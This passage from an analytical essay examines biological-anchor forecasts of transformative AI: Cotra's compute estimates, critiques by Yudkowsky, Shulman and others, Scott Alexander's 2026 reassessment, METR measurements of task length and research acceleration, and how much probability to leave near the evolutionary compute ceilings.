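The date for any one route is therefore the latest date overall. But Cotra's model estimates when a large training run becomes affordable, and problems with data or testing could delay success by years after that. She expected the model to give too high a probability for the very near future, when there would be little time to remove such obstacles, and too low a probability for dates like 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found another route. She ended up treating its dates as rough central estimates.

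Karnofsky's version is a sound use of the bounds as long as supply grows as projected, but so far supply has grown faster. His argument for 2060 relies on runs like those in Cotra's long-horizon estimate, whose median is 10^38 FLOP. Under the slower growth assumed earlier, effective compute would reach that level around 2041. His probabilities should shift to earlier dates, but by less than the full 19 years, because part of his confidence came from having decades to solve other problems.

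### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. He says the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. He argues that forecasters can graph only the first, and that not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

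He thinks biology doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and computers use resources too differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, so a prediction based on the brain's computation only looks more reasonable.

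Yudkowsky recalls someone calculating around 2006 that evolution had used about 10^43 operations. He thought this was predictably far too high as an estimate of the compute needed to build AI. The figure was appealing because rerunning evolution wouldn't require anyone to understand how to design a mind. But people usually learn more over time, so he could predict that there would be a better method, though not that it would be gradient descent.

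This is a good argument against treating the evolutionary figure as a central estimate with errors equally likely in both directions, but not against using it as an upper bound, which is supposed to be too high. Karnofsky suspects that the person who gave the 10^43 figure may have meant it as a bound from the start.

The comparison with the brain's 20 watts is a bigger problem for the upper bounds, because it shows that a biological total can also be too low. By the age of 32, a brain has used about 2 × 10^10 joules. On the newest hardware, a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 2 × 10^14 joules, roughly 10,000 times as much, and still doesn't produce a model that can do everything a person can. A compute bound based on a single brain could be too low in the same way. The totals for evolution leave a much larger margin. The nervous systems in Cotra's count would have used about 2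 × 10^27 joules, more than a trillion times the energy of that run.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether the methods behind the bounds would work. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky answered that something close to that design is a strong contender, and that decades of further research would make the bound more likely to hold. Developers have since changed the training methods substantially, so nobody has run the exact test. But the models of 2026 still derive from that design and are far more capable than GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view.

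Another of his arguments is stronger. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, projected backwards, implies that the methods of 2006 were only about 50 times less efficient than those of 2021. Fifty times the compute should then have been enough to reproduce any 2021 result with the techniques of 2006, before deep learning took off, which hardly anyone would believe. Some results may be impossible with old methods at any realistic scale. In that case, 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms might not be enough, even if a modest improvement in algorithms would be. This is less of a problem for the evolution anchor, because a rerun of evolution would also search for the learning method.

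### Whether compute produces the methods

Carl Shulman, who had studied the evolutionary argument with Bostrom, replied that compute deserves its central place because it has changed so much more than anything else. Over the history of AI, available compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few. More compute also leads to better methods, because researchers can run more experiments and some techniques that were hopeless on smaller machines become worth using.

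He also thought the evolutionary figures were useful mainly for ruling out extremely high compute requirements. Since people have known advantages over evolution, he would start assigning less probability to requirements well below that ceiling. Rapid growth in spending on compute was then a reason to expect AI fairly soon, because about a decade of it would cover much of the gap between current training runs and amounts that should be more than enough. If growth in compute stopped, the yearly chance of success should fall.

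Chess provides some evidence on the relative importance of compute and methods. One participant in the discussion compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern chess program. A team with modern software could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute, while a team with the old software and modern hardware could have won with less than a thousandth. But methods matter much more if the goal is to match a program from 2015, because the old software could hardly reach that level on any computer.

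A possible explanation is that each method keeps improving over a limited range of compute. Within the old method's range, a new one may be only somewhat better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one levels off. Progress then looks smooth as long as researchers find the next method soon after the compute for it becomes available.

If that is how progress works, biological totals make sense as upper bounds. Another participant reasoned that if biology uses the best possible methods, researchers will match it with the same amount of compute, and if its methods are worse, they will match it with less. This reasoning doesn't support Cotra's brain-sized networks, because it doesn't show how much compute the next method will take.

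The reasoning also assumes that researchers catch up quickly once enough computation is available. Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and according to Yudkowsky, the fastest supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. Human-level AI did not follow within a few years. Moravec's threshold was probably too low, because he had counted the computation needed to run a mind and not to train one. But a forecaster in 2008 could easily have mistaken it for an upper bound on the computation needed.

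### The 2026 reassessment

The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and returned to it four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra's framework was mostly right apart from the rate of algorithmic progress, but her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those typical by 2026.

He also argues that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out, and a model that keeps only the brain-sized network with a medium horizon gives almost the same median. Cotra's weights support this. She put 25% on the human lifetime and short-horizon anchors combined, and dropping the evolution anchor and rescaling the other weights raises that to only 28%. The evolutionary ceiling therefore has very little influence on the chance of an early date in her model, unlike in an even spread.

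One critic of the reassessment found this defence unconvincing. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, but reaches that figure by giving a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. The two may cancel out, but the prime minister should still doubt the rest of the forecast. The critic thought the nematode figure should raise similar doubts, because the computation done by individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, and a careful forecaster would have noticed that and discarded the figure.

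The criticism is fair when the evolution anchor is used as a plausible estimate of the requirement, and Cotra did give it a 10% weight as one. It is weaker when the anchor is used as a ceiling, because counting irrelevant worms raises the ceiling, which makes it safer but less informative. The criticism also doesn't show that the estimates for brain-sized networks are wrong, since those are based on different evidence.

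David Schneider-Joseph, a co-author of the study on moving data between chips, found a more specific problem, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. One of Cotra's inputs was an estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would give much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can't show how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

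Correcting the growth rate doesn't fix an error in the starting point. A tenfold error shifts the date by almost two years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and by about one year at 10.7-fold growth. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared models with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which might avoid part of the problem. The correction mainly concerns the brain-sized networks. The count of 10^41 FLOP for evolution doesn't depend on kidneys or solar panels, though Cotra used her comparison with brains in deciding how widely to spread the probability around it.

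Alexander also considers an objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist, that Cotra's model does little more than assume computing will keep getting cheaper. Alexander replies that this is one background assumption among many. He is right about compute requirements that developers may reach within a decade, but Nostalgebraist is nearly right about requirements of 10^41 or 10^45 FLOP, because the forecast then depends almost entirely on whether growth continues for several more decades.

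Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before Cotra's dates, either because deep learning would work sooner than she expected or because researchers would find something better. So far it looks like deep learning worked sooner. Alexander sees no new paradigm, only a change around 2024, when models began using much more compute to produce answers.

Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly the kind of change he had meant. He argued that a new way of using compute can upset a forecast without replacing deep learning, and said he had not mentioned reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning publicly because he didn't want to encourage it. His essay therefore deserves credit for the general warning but not for a specific prediction. The episode supports using the biological figures only as ceilings, because the change reduced the training compute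 needed for many tasks and gave no reason to raise any ceiling.

### What AI can do far below the ceilings

The strongest new evidence is that AI can already do a lot with comparatively little compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, which is at least ten orders of magnitude below 10^36 and fifteen below 10^41. Even in 2020 terms, the largest known run is more than six orders of magnitude below 10^36 and eleven below 10^41.

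In November 2026, METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would go from 27-hour tasks to month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) by August 2027, and to year-long tasks (about 2,000 working hours) in the autumn of 2028. This extrapolation is risky, but the step from day-long to year-long tasks may take only about two years.

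Alexander takes earlier METR results as evidence against Cotra's short-horizon estimate, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and transformative AI hasn't arrived. But Cotra's horizon concerns learning signals during training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. The short-horizon estimate also has a median of 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms, about 30 times the largest known run, so developers haven't yet tested it.

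The evidence is strongest for tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November results reduce this concern somewhat because they also show improvement on hard-to-score tasks, though they don't show that models can run a company or a research programme for years.

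AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR examined internal data from Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

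The assessment is still much better evidence than what existed in spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

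With faster research, effective compute reaches any given ceiling sooner. If effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year and began growing twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the wait for 10^36 FLOP would shrink from about six years to three. This is only a rough guide, because METR measured progress on tasks, not effective compute, and physical supply can't speed up as easily as software can. But METR's measurements suggest that AI can contribute a lot to progress well before a training run reaches the compute Davidson thought necessary for full automation.

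Compute used at answer time is another reason to expect success below the ceilings. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per generated token, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of what Meta used to train Llama. On a hard problem, a developer can let the model think a thousand times longer and still use negligible compute compared with a larger training run.

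But users pay for this compute each time they use the model, while a developer pays for training once. One reader of the debate argued that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. The expense limits how widely people can use long reasoning, but matters less for a few valuable tasks such as AI research. Developers can also train the next model on the results, so that it needs less reasoning to reach the same answers.

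### How much probability is left near the ceilings

Each larger training run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out a low compute requirement and makes all the remaining ones more likely. If the probability is spread evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^27 to 10^45 FLOP, the top four start with 22% of it and have 26% after runs of 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP have failed. A forecaster who looked only at whether transformative AI had arrived would therefore become slightly more pessimistic each year that it had not.

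What the models can do points the other way. Cotra gave 20% to the evolution anchor and to requirements beyond all her anchors. Dropping the human lifetime anchor, whose median of 10^28 FLOP developers have passed in 2020 terms, raises this to 21%. Suppose the abilities of late 2026 are five times as likely if the requirement is lower than if it is this high. The 21% then falls to

0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.79 × 5) ≈ 5%.

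If today's abilities are only twice as likely, it falls to 12%. Nobody can measure this ratio, but a ratio of five seems modest. If transformative AI needed eleven orders of magnitude more effective compute, it would be surprising that models can already complete day-long programming tasks and noticeably accelerate AI research.

The answer also depends on the definition of transformative AI. On a looser definition, AI could qualify by automating most AI research, or enough science and office work to change the economy, while people did the rest. A few tasks that were hard to automate would then hardly matter. It is hard to justify more than a few percent probability that AI of this kind would require around 10^41 FLOP or more, and 10^36 FLOP looks more like a generous upper bound than a middle estimate.

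Under Davidson's stricter standard of full automation, the hardest cognitive task sets the requirement:

requirement for full automation = largest of (requirement for task 1, requirement for task 2, …).

A single skill that needs years of experience for each learning signal could raise the compute requirement to near Cotra's long-horizon estimate of 10^38 FLOP, even if models did everything else well at 10^30. The successes of 2026 are weaker evidence here because they mostly involve tasks that are easy to score. On this definition, it is reasonable to keep around 10% probability on requirements near or above the evolutionary figures. Much of that 10% should go to the possibility that no amount of compute is enough without better data or a new method, rather than to the range from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP.

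Some definitions are stricter still. The one used in the 2022 forecasting tournament required economic growth of more than 15% in one year, which would also take factories, robots, permits and customers. A larger training run doesn't supply these, so even a perfectly reliable bound on training compute couldn't give a latest date for such growth.
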